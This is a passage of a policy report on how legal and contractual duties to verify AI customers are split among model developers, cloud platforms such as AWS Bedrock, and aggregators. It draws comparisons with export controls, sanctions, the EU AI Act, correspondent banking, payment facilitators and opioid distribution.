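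"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length in bits of the numbers it processes. An Nvidia H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 of those chips, whether they are in a single data centre or in several that are linked and share work. The rule also covers chips whose use changes after purchase. If an operator in Malaysia bought chips for local customers and then rented 1,000 H100s to a company in Shenzhen, it would need a licence even though the chips hadn't moved.

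Data centres that already served such customers have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from the effective date, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". The public can comment until 19 January 2027. Stan (2026) reports in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that the recommendation systems used by online shops and social media companies are exempt.

The same rule requires licences to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the government sees a high risk that the chips will be diverted to someone else. Companies with US headquarters are exempt from this licence requirement if the exporter files reports. The exemption should help Amazon, Microsoft and Google build data centres in those countries, but it doesn't seem to excuse them from the separate requirement about Chinese customers.

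That requirement applies when chips are exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country, so it probably doesn't cover chips that have never left the United States. The bureau's announcement also refers to data centres in third countries. Stan describes the requirement more broadly, as applying to any data centre, anywhere.

It's much less clear whether the rule covers a Chinese-owned company that only calls a model through an API. The rule covers computing power provided "to or for" such a company, and a platform in Singapore that answers the company's prompts is using its chips for the company. The exemption for recommendation systems also suggests that the rule can apply to running a model as well as training one, because otherwise many of those systems wouldn't need an exemption. But an API customer usually shares the model with thousands of others, and neither law firms'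 summaries nor the bureau's announcement explains how to divide a shared chip among them.

Few customers would come near the threshold through API calls alone. But the threshold seems to apply to all the relevant customers at a data centre combined, so hundreds of small Chinese-owned accounts could matter if API use counts. An operator close to the limit would then have to find out which accounts have a Chinese parent. It couldn't safely avoid asking, because under US export rules "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability, and the government can infer that awareness from a company's deliberate disregard of the facts.

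The controls on buying chips already included this ownership test. In May, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) reminded exporters that they needed licences for buyers whose ultimate parent had its headquarters in China, and that this requirement predated the Biden administration's last set of chip rules. Export law would therefore treat the Dublin start-up as Chinese if it tried to buy advanced chips, but only Anthropic's own policy treats it as Chinese when it calls Claude.

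One set of US chip rules explicitly requires customer checks. In January 2026 BIS began to consider licences to export Nvidia's H200 chips to China and Macau. Under conditions published in the Federal Register (2026), the buyer must use "rigorous Know Your Customer (KYC) procedures" to prevent unauthorised remote use of the chips. The exporter must also list remote users who are in China, Russia, Iran and five other places, or who have parent companies there. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* describes these users as users of infrastructure as a service, so the list seems to cover customers who rent the chips rather than everyone who prompts a chatbot running on them.

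### Is an API call an export?

For years the US government held that providing computing power through the cloud was not subject to export rules. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, traces this position to a 2009 opinion from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which the bureau reaffirmed in 2014. BIS took a similar view of software. Letting foreigners remotely use a program on a US server did not count as an export, as long as they couldn't download the program and didn't receive its code, a licence key or controlled technology.

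An ordinary API call fits that description well. A customer in Toronto sends Claude a question and receives text, while the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, stay on the server. Wiley reads the November rule as only narrowing the bureau's old position, with respect to large amounts of computing power.

The June order to Anthropic took the opposite approach by requiring a licence before foreigners could use two models that they couldn't download. Commerce has since withdrawn the requirement, but the order showed that the department was willing to treat access as an export when it was worried enough about a model. Developers can't be sure that it won't do so again.

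When a developer installs a model on a cloud platform's servers abroad, the model's weights cross a border even if no customer gets a copy. In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* created an export control on the weights of certain advanced closed models. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it wouldn't enforce the framework, and the November 2026 rule removed the classification for weights. The control would mostly have affected the developer's dealings with the platform, not the platform's dealings with its customers.

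A model's answer can also contain controlled information. Releasing it to a foreigner in the United States is a deemed export, which the rules treat as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. Published information is generally not controlled, so most of what a model writes raises no problem.

Suppose an aerospace company loads restricted engine designs into a search tool built on Claude, which it accesses through AWS. An engineer from India on a work visa asks the tool a question, and the answer reproduces part of a design. The company has probably made a deemed export to India. It is the obvious party to hold responsible, because it put the designs in the tool and gave the engineer a login, while AWS saw only a correctly signed request.

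The deemed export rule is harder to apply when a model works out controlled know-how that nobody put in the prompt. The developer trained the model, the platform ran it and the customer gave the engineer access. The definition of a deemed export wasn't written for a release with three contributors, and it doesn't specify which of them made the release.

Some export rules apply to services even when no controlled item crosses a border. They forbid US companies and citizens from knowingly supporting military intelligence in certain countries, or foreign work on missiles or nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. If AWS or Anthropic learned that a customer was using Claude to design a missile for a country covered by those rules, continuing to serve it could be a crime. Although the prohibition is strong, it gives companies little reason to verify customers because it depends on what they know.

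### Sanctions apply to everyone in the chain

US sanctions are simpler and bind Anthropic, AWS and OpenRouter equally, whichever is the seller of record. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control keeps lists of people and companies that Americans may not deal with, and it restricts most trade with a few places, such as Iran and North Korea. With some exceptions, these restrictions cover services, so they apply to answering a prompt as well as renting out a server.

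The restrictions also cover unlisted companies if sanctioned people or companies together own at least 50% of them. Treasury counts ownership one step at a time, so in the earlier chain of 60% stakes from Shenzhen through Singapore to Ireland, the restrictions would cover the Irish company if the Shenzhen company were on a list. Anthropic could use the same method for its ownership policy.

A seller can face civil penalties even if it did not know that its customer was sanctioned. Treasury doesn't prescribe an identity check, but it considers the quality of a company's compliance programme when it sets a penalty. Screening names and countries against sanctions lists therefore gives a platform a partial defence, but a platform that never asks who owns its customers is taking a risk that regulators have warned companies about for years.

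Chinese ownership alone doesn't trigger sanctions. The Dublin start-up would pass a sanctions check unless one of its owners was on a sanctions list. As far as the published accounts show, most of the Chinese laboratories' suppliers would pass too. Anthropic's policy excludes far more customers than sanctions law does, and a platform that fails to apply it usually breaches a contract rather than the law.

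### Where the EU AI Act puts a cloud platform

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, assigns companies duties by role. The provider of a general-purpose model is the company that develops it, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. A company that builds the model into a product is a "downstream provider" and has duties for the resulting system. A company that uses the system in its work is a "deployer". For the contract-summarising app, Anthropic is the model's provider, the firm is the downstream provider, and the paralegal's employer is the deployer.

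AWS is harder to classify. The Act defines distributors as companies that make an AI *system* available, and it distinguishes a system from the model inside it. A model offered only through an API is probably not a system. AWS may be offering a system if it adds a chat window, but the Act's specific duties for distributors concern high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. A platform that only hosts someone else's general-purpose model therefore seems to have no duty under the Act's chapter on those models.

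The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 support this reading. They treat an API and a cloud service as ways for a provider to place its model on the market, and they state that a developer that uploads its model to another company's repository is still the provider. So it shouldn't matter much that AWS is the seller of record for gpt-oss while OpenAI is the seller of its proprietary models.

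A platform can become a provider, for example by putting its own name on the model or modifying it heavily. The guidelines suggest, as a rule of thumb, that a company becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Ordinary fine-tuning by a Bedrock customer would fall far short of that.

Under the EU AI Act, providers of general-purpose models must document their models, give downstream providers the information they need to build on them safely, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of the most capable models, those with "systemic risk", must also evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, protect it against theft, and track and report serious incidents. Most of the information therefore goes from the developer towards the customer. The Act doesn't require information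 to go from the customer towards the developer, which customer verification needs.

Anthropic must report serious incidents on Bedrock, but the Act doesn't require AWS, as the host, to tell Anthropic about them.

The Code of Practice, also from July 2025, comes a little closer to customer checks. Providers can voluntarily use it to show that they comply with the Act, and Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have signed it. Its safety chapter lists limiting API access to vetted users as one example of how to reduce risk, and asks developers to make it easier for others to report incidents to them. Amazon signed as a developer of its own models, so its signature doesn't commit AWS to vetting Claude's customers. But if Anthropic relies on vetted access to keep a risk acceptable, it needs that vetting to work on Bedrock as well.

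The EU AI Act's duties on providers of general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, and under the Act's timetable the Commission could fine those providers from 2 August 2026. Providers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The rules for high-risk systems were originally due in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them until December 2027 or later. That delay would affect companies that build products on models much more than it would affect the platforms.

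### State laws and the White House accord

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to "frontier developers", defined as those that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. They must publish a report when they release a new model, and must normally notify the state of critical safety incidents within 15 days. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks.

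The California law imposes no duties for Claude on a platform that hosts it, because the platform didn't train the model. The law would cover Google for Gemini if the model is large enough, but not for selling Anthropic's models alongside it. The developer's report must describe any general restrictions on how people may use the model, but the law doesn't require anyone to check that customers obey them.

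New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, is similar after amendments and is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. It too places the reporting duty on large developers, who must report safety incidents within 72 hours. A developer with a model on Bedrock could therefore have to report an incident that only AWS can see. The 72 hours generally start when the developer learns of the incident or has good reason to believe it happened. This protects a developer that AWS hasn't told, but it doesn't help the state get the information.

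An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required operators of large computing clusters to identify any customer who bought enough computing power to train a very large model. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. Its customer checks, like those in the federal proposal of that year, concerned model training.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a set of voluntary commitments that companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. On 3 December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Google runs a cloud platform, but none of the reported commitments concern cloud customers. Amazon and Microsoft weren't among the six companies. Minimum standards for internal controls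 are due by 31 January 2027 and could conceivably cover access to models through other companies.

### Who owes what

The table covers duties in force in early December 2026. It leaves out voluntary commitments and the 2024 identification proposal, which never took effect. The entries for hosting and forwarding are based on a reading of the laws' definitions, and no court is known to have ruled on this point.

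| Layer | US sanctions | US export rules | EU AI Act | California's frontier law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Must not serve sanctioned parties | Must not export controlled items without a licence or knowingly support weapons work | Documentation; for the most capable models, risk reduction and incident reports | Public reports, incident notices and, for large developers, a risk framework |
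| Platform that runs the model | Same | Same, plus possible licences for chips in overseas data centres that serve Chinese-owned companies | None for hosting alone | None for hosting alone |
| Aggregator | Same, if it is a US company | Same as the developer's, though forwarding a prompt seldom involves a controlled item | None for forwarding alone | None for forwarding alone |
| Company that builds an app | Same, if it is a US company | Must control which foreigners see restricted technical data | Duties for its own system, such as telling people that they are talking to an AI | None, unless it trains a frontier model |

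The biggest gap in US law concerns ownership. The law can require a licence before a Chinese-owned company buys advanced chips or rents hundreds of them abroad, but a seller that gives the same company access to a model trained on tens of thousands of those chips has no general legal duty to find out who owns the company. There is a reasonable case for this difference, because renting hundreds of chips lets a customer build a model and keep it, while an API provides only answers, which the seller can stop at any time. The case is weaker if, as Anthropic alleges, Chinese laboratories use millions of those answers to train their own models.

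The EU and California both require developers to report serious incidents, but neither requires platforms to pass on the misuse they see. When AWS took over the review of Fable traffic from Anthropic, it gained the information that review provides, but not the developer's duty to report serious incidents.

These laws barely mention aggregators. Only the 2024 proposal extended its requirements to a service's resellers, and it was written for rented servers. If Commerce had finalised it with a definition broad enough to include models, foreign aggregators would have needed written programmes to verify their customers, and AWS would have had to close the accounts of any that didn't maintain one.

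## How do banks and other trades share customer checks with intermediaries?

Banks, card companies and medicine wholesalers have worked for decades under rules like those in the 2024 proposal, which make a supplier answer for its resellers. How well their rules would suit AI depends on whether a regulator supervises the intermediary, whether the supplier can undo a bad sale or trace harm back to a customer, and how much the supplier sees of what customers do.

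### Using another bank's check

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) is an intergovernmental body that sets anti-money-laundering standards that countries write into their own laws. Recommendation 17 of those standards (FATF, 2012, last amended June 2026) covers reliance, in which one institution accepts another's customer check in place of its own.

When a stockbroker introduces a company to a bank, the bank can use the broker's findings on who the company is, who owns it and what the account is for, if national law allows it. The bank must get this information immediately. It must also satisfy itself that the broker will provide copies of the documents on request and that someone supervises the broker's customer checks. It must consider the risks of the country where the broker is based. Recommendation 17 doesn't let the bank pass on the job of monitoring the account afterwards. The bank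 also keeps final responsibility for the check, even if it was the broker who accepted a forged passport.

The US rule is kinder to the bank. Under eCFR's *Customer identification program requirements for banks*, a bank can rely on another financial institution for a customer they share if three conditions hold:

- The reliance is reasonable in the circumstances.
- The other institution must by law run an anti-money-laundering programme, and a federal financial regulator oversees it.
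- The other institution signs a contract to certify every year that it has put its programme in place and will carry out the bank's checks.

When the U.S. Treasury issued the rule in 2003, it explained that a bank that meets all of these conditions isn't responsible if the other institution does the checks badly. If any condition is missing, the bank is solely responsible. The bank also remains responsible when an agent, such as a car dealer, checks a borrower's identity on its behalf. Excusing a bank that meets the conditions is easier to defend because a regulator can still punish the institution that made the mistake.

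Relying on intermediaries to check customers failed badly at Mossack Fonseca, the Panamanian law firm at the centre of the 2016 Panama Papers leak. The firm set up companies for clients it rarely dealt with directly, and let outside lawyers and other intermediaries vouch for them. The law in the British Virgin Islands, where it was busiest, allowed this at the time, according to EuroLatamLex's *Panama Papers Mossack Fonseca was unable to identify company owners*. Two months after discovering the leak, the firm still couldn't identify the owners of more than 70% of its 28,500 active companies there, as OCCRP's *Inside the Fall of Mossack Fonseca* (2018) reports. Its staff emailed intermediaries for documents that should have been available on request. A Swiss adviser who acted for 80 of the companies replied that one client had disappeared.

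The British Virgin Islands' regulator fined Mossack Fonseca $440,000 in November 2016, the largest fine in the territory's history according to ICIJ's *BVI Hits Mossack Fonseca With Largest Fine Ever After Panama Papers Investigation* (2016). One of the eight breaches listed in the BVI Financial Services Commission's *Enforcement Action* (2016) was a failure to ensure that clients introduced by third parties had been verified. Mossack Fonseca wasn't a bank, and the fine also covered failures in its own checks, but a bank could make the same mistake if it never tests whether it can get the documents.

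An AI developer could copy the contract, the annual certificate and the right to obtain documents. Anthropic, for example, could ask AWS for a sample of customer files each year and see how long AWS takes to send them. The US rule that relieves a bank of responsibility for an intermediary's checks would be harder to copy, because no regulator examines how AWS checks the customers who call a model. If Anthropic were relieved of responsibility for those checks, there might be nobody responsible for them.

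A company that relies on another firm's customer checks also learns only what those checks covered. If Anthropic relied on AWS's sign-up steps, it would still learn nothing about the Dublin start-up's owner in Shenzhen. A US bank following the identification rule might not learn about the owner either, because the rule requires it to look into the people who control a company's account only in some cases where it can't otherwise verify the company's identity. FATF's standard does cover owners.

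### Checking the bank instead of its customers

A small bank in Tallinn that wants to make dollar payments opens an account with a large bank in New York, which makes the payments for it. The New York bank is the correspondent, and the Tallinn bank is the respondent. An exporter that uses the Tallinn bank has no contract with the New York bank, just as a firm that buys Claude through OpenRouter may have none with AWS.

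Under FATF's Recommendation 13, the New York bank has to examine the Tallinn bank but doesn't have to check the timber exporter. FATF's *Guidance on correspondent banking services* (2016) says the New York bank should find out who owns the Tallinn bank, what kinds of customers it serves, how well its regulator supervises it and whether its controls against money laundering are sound. For riskier relationships, the New York bank might read an independent audit, interview compliance staff or visit. Its senior managers must approve the relationship.

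The correspondent then monitors the payments. If one looks odd, it asks the respondent about the customer behind it. It may ask how long the respondent has known the customer, who owns the company and why the company is paying this particular supplier. Under FATF's Recommendation 16, cross-border payments also carry information about the sender and recipient. FATF strengthened that recommendation in June 2025, and Regulation Tomorrow's *FATF consults on guidance to increase payment transparency* (2026) reports that countries are expected to apply the changes by the end of 2030.

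Some correspondent accounts resemble AI resale. In a "nested" relationship, a third bank reaches the correspondent through the respondent, much as Hugging Face's customers reach some models through OpenRouter. The correspondent must know about these relationships and look for any the respondent hasn't disclosed. In a "payable-through" account, the respondent's customers use the correspondent's account directly. The correspondent must be able to identify the person using the account and be satisfied that the respondent has checked that person and will supply the records on request. An aggregator's customer is probably closer to this second case, because the customer writes the prompts that Claude answers, so the stricter payable-through rule would be the fairer comparison.

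Danske Bank's Estonian branch is the best-known failure. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, the branch served high-risk customers outside Estonia, including in Russia, and Danske deceived US banks about those customers and the branch's controls. ERR News' *Danske Bank pleads guilty to resolve Estonia money-laundering investigation* reports that Danske knew the US banks wouldn't open or keep dollar accounts for the branch without the required information. Danske pleaded guilty in 2022 and forfeited about $2 billion.

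The lies only partly explain why Deutsche Bank cleared more than $267 billion for the branch between 2007 and 2015, a figure from the New York regulator's order quoted in OCCRP's *Deutsche Bank Fined for Dealings with Epstein and Money Laundering Banks*. At least $150 billion of that came from Russia and other former Soviet states. Deutsche's own staff had warned of the risk more than five years before the bank pulled out, according to BloombergQuint's *Danske, Deutsche Ignored Estonia Risks in Lucrative Setup*. The bank gave the branch its highest risk rating in 2010 but worried about its wider business with Danske. A model developer might have the same worry about a cloud platform that brings it thousands of customers and also invests in it.

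In 2020 New York's financial regulator fined Deutsche Bank $150 million over its dealings with the foreign banks Danske and FBME and the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. JPMorgan had already dropped all three as clients (Berthelsen 2020, *Deutsche Bank eagerly took on clients dumped by JP Morgan Chase*). A customer that AWS bans can likewise try to get access to AI models through Google.

A developer could examine an aggregator the way a correspondent examines a respondent, by testing its sign-up process and asking what it does about blocked customers. The monitoring would be harder to copy. The New York bank sees each payment it makes, so it knows which customer to ask about. On Bedrock, AWS rather than Anthropic would have to notice an odd request and ask about it. Aggregators also have no equivalent of a banking supervisor whose work the developer could assess.

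Banking also shows that pressure on the supplier can backfire. FATF issued its guidance because banks were dropping whole countries and classes of customer. Their reasons included fear of penalties, low profits, and the belief that they had to check their customers' customers. Dropping customers this way can push payments into unregulated channels. If developers faced heavy penalties for every customer of every aggregator, some might stop selling through aggregators, and the hidden relays would gain customers.

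### Answering for small merchants

A florist who takes cards through a company such as Square usually doesn't have her own merchant account with a bank. Square is a payment facilitator, a company that signs up small merchants and processes their card payments under an arrangement with an acquiring bank. The acquiring bank belongs to a card network, such as Visa or Mastercard, and is responsible to the network for the facilitator and all its merchants.

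Suppose the florist takes $60 for a bouquet that never arrives. The buyer complains to the bank that issued the card, which reverses the payment (a "chargeback"). The acquiring bank has to cover the $60 and collects it from the facilitator, which collects it from the florist. If the florist has vanished, the facilitator loses the money, and if the facilitator has also gone bankrupt, the acquiring bank loses it. The acquiring bank therefore has a financial reason to check the facilitator, and the facilitator has one to check the florist.

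Card networks require the acquiring bank to register the payment facilitator, and the facilitator to verify each merchant. Payments carry both the merchant's name and the facilitator's, so the network can tell the facilitator's merchants apart. A merchant whose annual payment volume passes a set limit (for many years, $1 million) has to sign a contract directly with the acquiring bank. Mastercard also forbids one facilitator from working through another, so its network has no equivalent of an AI aggregator that buys from another aggregator.

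When an acquiring bank drops a merchant for reasons such as fraud or too many chargebacks, it has to add the merchant to a Mastercard list called MATCH, usually within five days. Other acquirers check the list before they sign up a merchant, and an entry normally stays for five years. JPMorgan's former clients would have found it harder to move to Deutsche if correspondent banks had kept such a list. But a mistaken listing can be devastating, because few acquirers will then accept the merchant.

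Card networks can fine the acquiring bank, which usually passes the fine down the chain. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can also sue a processor that helps fraudulent merchants. In 2019 it alleged that Allied Wallet, a payment processor, had helped fraudulent merchants get past banks' checks with shell companies and dummy websites. The settlement included a $110 million judgment. Allied Wallet earned its income from the merchants it was supposed to screen, and the threat of chargebacks evidently didn't make it screen them properly.

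In June 2025, Paddle, a British company that sells software on behalf of other firms, agreed to pay $5 million to settle a similar case. The commission alleged that Paddle had processed charges for deceptive tech-support schemes through its own merchant accounts, which made it harder for banks and card networks to see who was behind the sales. No court tested these claims. An AI developer that sees only an aggregator's API key has much the same difficulty identifying the customers behind the requests.

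The card networks created most of these rules by contract, without waiting for a law. Developers could do the same, for example by requiring aggregators to send a stable customer number with each request or to introduce their largest customers directly. Anthropic already has to approve very high quotas on Bedrock, so it could check the customer as part of that approval.

Chargebacks would be the hardest part to copy. They work because a florist's customer notices when a bouquet doesn't arrive and can find the seller's name on the card statement. A shipping company hit by extortionists doesn't know which model they used, if any. A facilitator can also set aside part of the florist's takings to cover disputes, but $5 of OpenRouter credit won't cover the damage from a serious cyberattack.

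### Watching a pharmacy's orders

US distributors of controlled medicines, such as the opioid painkillers oxycodone and hydrocodone, have to monitor what pharmacies buy. Both distributors and pharmacies must register with the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA). Under a federal regulation from the early 1970s, a distributor must run a system that detects suspicious orders and must report them to the DEA. Suspicious orders include those of unusual size or frequency and those that depart substantially from the pharmacy's normal pattern. Congress wrote the duty into statute in 2018.

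A distributor that reports a suspicious order must also either refuse to ship it or investigate until it has dispelled the suspicion. A federal appeals court upheld this DEA rule in *Masters Pharmaceutical v. DEA* (2017). The DEA had revoked the registration that Masters, a distributor, needed to sell controlled medicines. Since 2018, a distributor that fails to report suspicious opioid orders has also faced civil penalties of up to $100,000 per violation, before adjustment for inflation.

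Each distributor normally saw only its own sales. If a pharmacy bought 10,000 tablets a month from each of five distributors, each might consider its order ordinary, even though the pharmacy was getting 50,000. A congressional investigation found that distributors shipped 20.8 million hydrocodone and oxycodone pills to two pharmacies in Williamson, a West Virginia town of about 2,900 people, between 2006 and 2016. That is about 650 pills a year for every resident, although the pharmacies also served people from elsewhere.

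The DEA could see each pharmacy's total opioid purchases because distributors had to report their sales to its database, but for years it didn't share the combined figures with them. In February 2018 it let distributors look up how many others had recently sold a drug to a pharmacy. A 2018 law required it to share total quantities too, but not the competitors' names. Three large distributors also agreed to set up an independent clearinghouse for their data, as part of a settlement worth up to $21 billion that took effect in 2022.

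A partial view was only one cause, and perhaps not the main one. McKesson, one of the three, filled more than 1.6 million orders for controlled substances from a warehouse in Colorado between 2008 and 2013. It reported 16 as suspicious, all tied to one customer it had recently dropped, according to the Justice Department. McKesson paid $150 million in 2017 to settle allegations about its reporting and controls. In 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general found that the DEA had also been slow to respond to the epidemic and hadn't made good use of its own data.

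The distributors' share of the blame is still in dispute. In 2022 a federal judge ruled for the same three companies in a West Virginia case, partly because doctors' prescriptions had driven the orders. An appeals court overturned the ruling in 2025.

Because the extortion group used three accounts, no company saw all three of its questions, just as no distributor sees every order from a pharmacy that buys from five. A clearinghouse for AI could tell AWS that two other sellers had recently raised concerns about a customer, without naming the sellers or revealing the prompts. It would first need a way to recognise the customer across sellers. Every pharmacy has a DEA registration number, but the group's three firms would look unrelated unless someone found their common owner.

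AI companies would also find it harder to define a suspicious order. A distributor can count pills and compare a pharmacy with others of its size. Token counts might reveal a relay or a campaign to copy a model, but the extortion group sent only three short questions, and somebody would have to read them to see anything wrong.

### Undoing a sale and tracing the harm

Nobody can take back an answer once a model has given it. In this respect AI is more like medicine than banking, because a bank can sometimes freeze money before the recipient moves it on. But an AI platform can refuse a customer's next request within moments, while a drug distributor can do nothing about pills already on the pharmacy's shelf. Refusing further requests helps most against misuse that takes many of them, such as distillation, and hardly at all when one good answer is enough.

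The last row of the table describes Claude on Bedrock in late 2026, where the supplier is Anthropic and the intermediary is AWS.

| Arrangement | Who supervises the intermediary's checks | Can anyone undo the sale or payment? | What connects harm to a customer | What the supplier sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliance between banks | A financial regulator | Sometimes, if the money hasn't moved on | Identity and account records | All activity in the account it holds |
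| Correspondent banking | The respondent's regulator | Sometimes, if the money hasn't moved on | Names and account details in the payment message | Each payment, but often not the reason for it |
| Payment facilitators | The acquiring bank and card network, plus a regulator in some countries | Often, through a chargeback | The card record and the buyer's complaint | Payments and disputes |
| Controlled medicines | The DEA and state pharmacy regulators | No, once a patient has the pills | Order records, as far as the pharmacy | Its own sales, plus some combined figures since 2018 |
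| Claude on Bedrock | No regulator | No, but AWS can block the next request | AWS's records, if it kept any | Some usage information, but no prompts |

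## How should responsibility be divided between developer and platform?

A US bank can rely on another bank's customer check partly because a regulator supervises the other bank. AI developers and cloud platforms have to divide the work of checking customers without that supervision. The work includes at least seven duties, which needn't all fall to the same company. Someone has to establish the customer's legal identity, find its beneficial owner, learn its purpose and decide whether it qualifies for a restricted tier. Once the customer is using the model, someone has to monitor the customer, suspend its access if necessary, and report misuse to other companies or the authorities.

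The table covers a model that the cloud platform runs, such as Claude on Bedrock. Its entries are judgements based on how that arrangement worked in late 2026.

| Duty | Who has the information | Who can act | Who pays for a mistake | Who gains from laxity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal identity | The platform, from billing; the developer, if the customer applied to it directly | The platform can refuse an account | Victims of a fraudster; honest customers who can't get in | Platform and developer, through sales |
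| Beneficial owner | The customer and company registers | Whichever company asks | The developer, if a barred rival copies its model | Mostly the platform |
| Purpose | The customer | Whichever company asks | Victims of misuse | Platform and developer, through sales |
| Tier eligibility | The applicant has the evidence; the developer knows what the model can do | The developer approves; the platform turns on access | Victims of misuse; defenders wrongly refused | Platform and developer, though few customers are involved |
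| Monitoring | The platform | The platform | Victims; customers whose confidential prompts someone reads | The platform, which saves on staff |
| Suspension | The platform, or the developer if it has evidence from elsewhere | The platform | A customer wrongly cut off, and its own clients | The platform, which keeps the revenue |
| Reporting to others | The platform | Either company | The next seller, if nobody reports; a customer wrongly accused | Both, if a report would embarrass them |

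The companies that gain from lax customer checks are rarely the ones they harm most. The hidden relays are the extreme case. *AI Distillation Attacks*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, points out that relays earn more as they sell more access, so stopping the mass copying of a model would cost them money. AWS and Anthropic also earn more when customers use more, but they have reputations to protect.

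The developer's and platform's interests differ most over ownership. If a Chinese laboratory trains a rival model on Claude's answers, Anthropic gains a competitor, while AWS has already been paid for the traffic. Amazon's investment in Anthropic brings their interests closer together.

The two companies would also have to agree on what counts as an owner. Commerce's 2024 proposal defined a beneficial owner as an individual who has substantial control over the customer or holds at least 25% of it, according to the text in AGORA. Anthropic's rule depends on where the customer's parent companies have their headquarters. AWS could follow the 25% definition and record only the founders who run the Dublin start-up. To find the company in Shenzhen, it would have to record every company in the ownership chain.

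### The case for checking at the cloud

Much of the argument for giving these duties to cloud companies comes from two papers co-written by researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). Both are about customers who rent computing power, not those who call a finished model.

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposes that the US government require cloud companies to verify anyone who rents enough computing power to train a frontier model. A cloud company might collect proof of incorporation, a list of directors, and the nationality and home address of every beneficial owner. It would check these details against government registers and ask what the customer planned to do. It would also watch for use that didn't fit those plans and report customers that matched a high-risk profile set by the government.

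They set the threshold high so that only a handful of customers would face the check. They estimate that GPT-4 cost $50 million to train. A hypothetical $200 for a thorough check would add 0.0004% to a budget of that size, but it is forty times the $5 that buys access to Claude through OpenRouter.

In *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), Heim, Fist and colleagues proposed four roles for cloud companies: protecting models and data, keeping records, verifying customers and their activities, and enforcing rules by cutting off access. They argued that cloud companies could probably tell whether a customer was training or running a model, and on what scale, from billing and usage data they mostly hold already, without looking at the customer's code or data. They did not cover services that sell ready-made models, but thought the same roles could help there too.

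That way of protecting privacy works poorly for ready-made models. Every Claude customer is running a model, so AWS learns nothing from knowing this, and the extortion group's three questions would use very little computing power. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) raises a similar doubt about heavier misuse, which may also use too little computing power for a cloud company to notice. Finding misuse usually requires examining the prompts, and the paper questions whether monitoring on the necessary scale would be legally and commercially viable.

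*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) argues that cloud companies can still act as intermediaries for model calls, since they serve those requests too. But nobody had worked out how to check customers who send huge numbers of small requests, many of them generated by software. Ansari also rated 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict the use of models. Commercial technology already existed for 15 of them, but their readiness depends on whether the company deploying the model cooperates, as AWS presumably would and a relay presumably wouldn't.

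### A vetted firm with a dishonest client

A hypothetical security firm with 30 staff uses a restricted cyber model on Bedrock. The developer has vetted the firm and approved its testing service. Clients name a server, sign a statement that they own it, and a few days later get a report on how an attacker could break in. One client is a genuine recruitment company with accurate records, but it names a competitor's server and uses the report to steal the competitor's list of candidates.

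Real firms sell comparable services, and there is no sign that their clients have misused them. Escape says its vetted access to Claude is for its own research and engineering teams, but that the work they do with it feeds into the automated testing product it sells. Ridge Security says its customers use its products, not the underlying model access. NopSec says its platform runs Claude through Bedrock and can bypass the default blocks on legitimate security work.

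OpenAI seems to forbid this arrangement for its own restricted access. *Trusted Access for Cyber* tells customers to reserve a separate organisation or workspace for approved internal security work, and not to enable the access on one that serves third parties. OpenAI's government tier also excludes resale, embedding and downstream use by third parties.

OpenAI's enrolment terms put much of the cost of a mistake on the firm. If somebody uses the firm's approved credentials in breach of those terms and a victim sues OpenAI, the firm must cover the claim, without OpenAI's usual limit on what a customer can owe. According to OpenAI's *Enterprise Trusted Access for Cyber*, these terms also apply to customers who come through Bedrock, alongside a Bedrock version of its services agreement. However, OpenAI can recover from a 30-person firm only as much as the firm can pay.

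### The developer decides everywhere

OpenAI and Anthropic already choose the customers for their restricted tiers, even when AWS has to enable access. Customers must therefore meet the same standard on every route, so a company that fails it gains nothing by trying another cloud. The developer also knows best what its model can do and may have seen similar applicants elsewhere.

BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, describes an approach in which AI companies check who uses their riskier models. A genuine security firm could then use such a model to look for flaws in a bank's software, but an unknown customer in North Korea couldn't. BlueDot also warns that the checks would cost money, keep some people out and tie users' names to conversations that may be very personal.

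For ordinary models, commercial rivalry complicates the plan. Anthropic sells Claude directly as well as through AWS, so a list of AWS's Claude customers would also give it sales leads. Anthropic avoids this problem for restricted tiers by having applicants use its own portal. Sending every Claude customer on AWS through that portal would be much harder, and many of them chose AWS to avoid adding another supplier. A company that used models from three developers would also have to pass three checks.

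Before the security firm is approved, the developer could ask how the firm confirms that a client owns a server. This is a useful question, and the developer is well placed to judge the answer. After approval, though, the developer can't see the firm's prompts on Bedrock.

Even automated monitoring may not help the developer much. According to Anthropic's *Real time cyber safeguards*, its cyber programme on Bedrock requires Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which sends alerts to the customer, so the firm would probably be the first to hear of anything suspicious. Anthropic might find out only when the victim complained. It could then withdraw its approval, but AWS would have to cut off access, and the firm's honest clients would lose the service too.

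### The platform decides for its own customers

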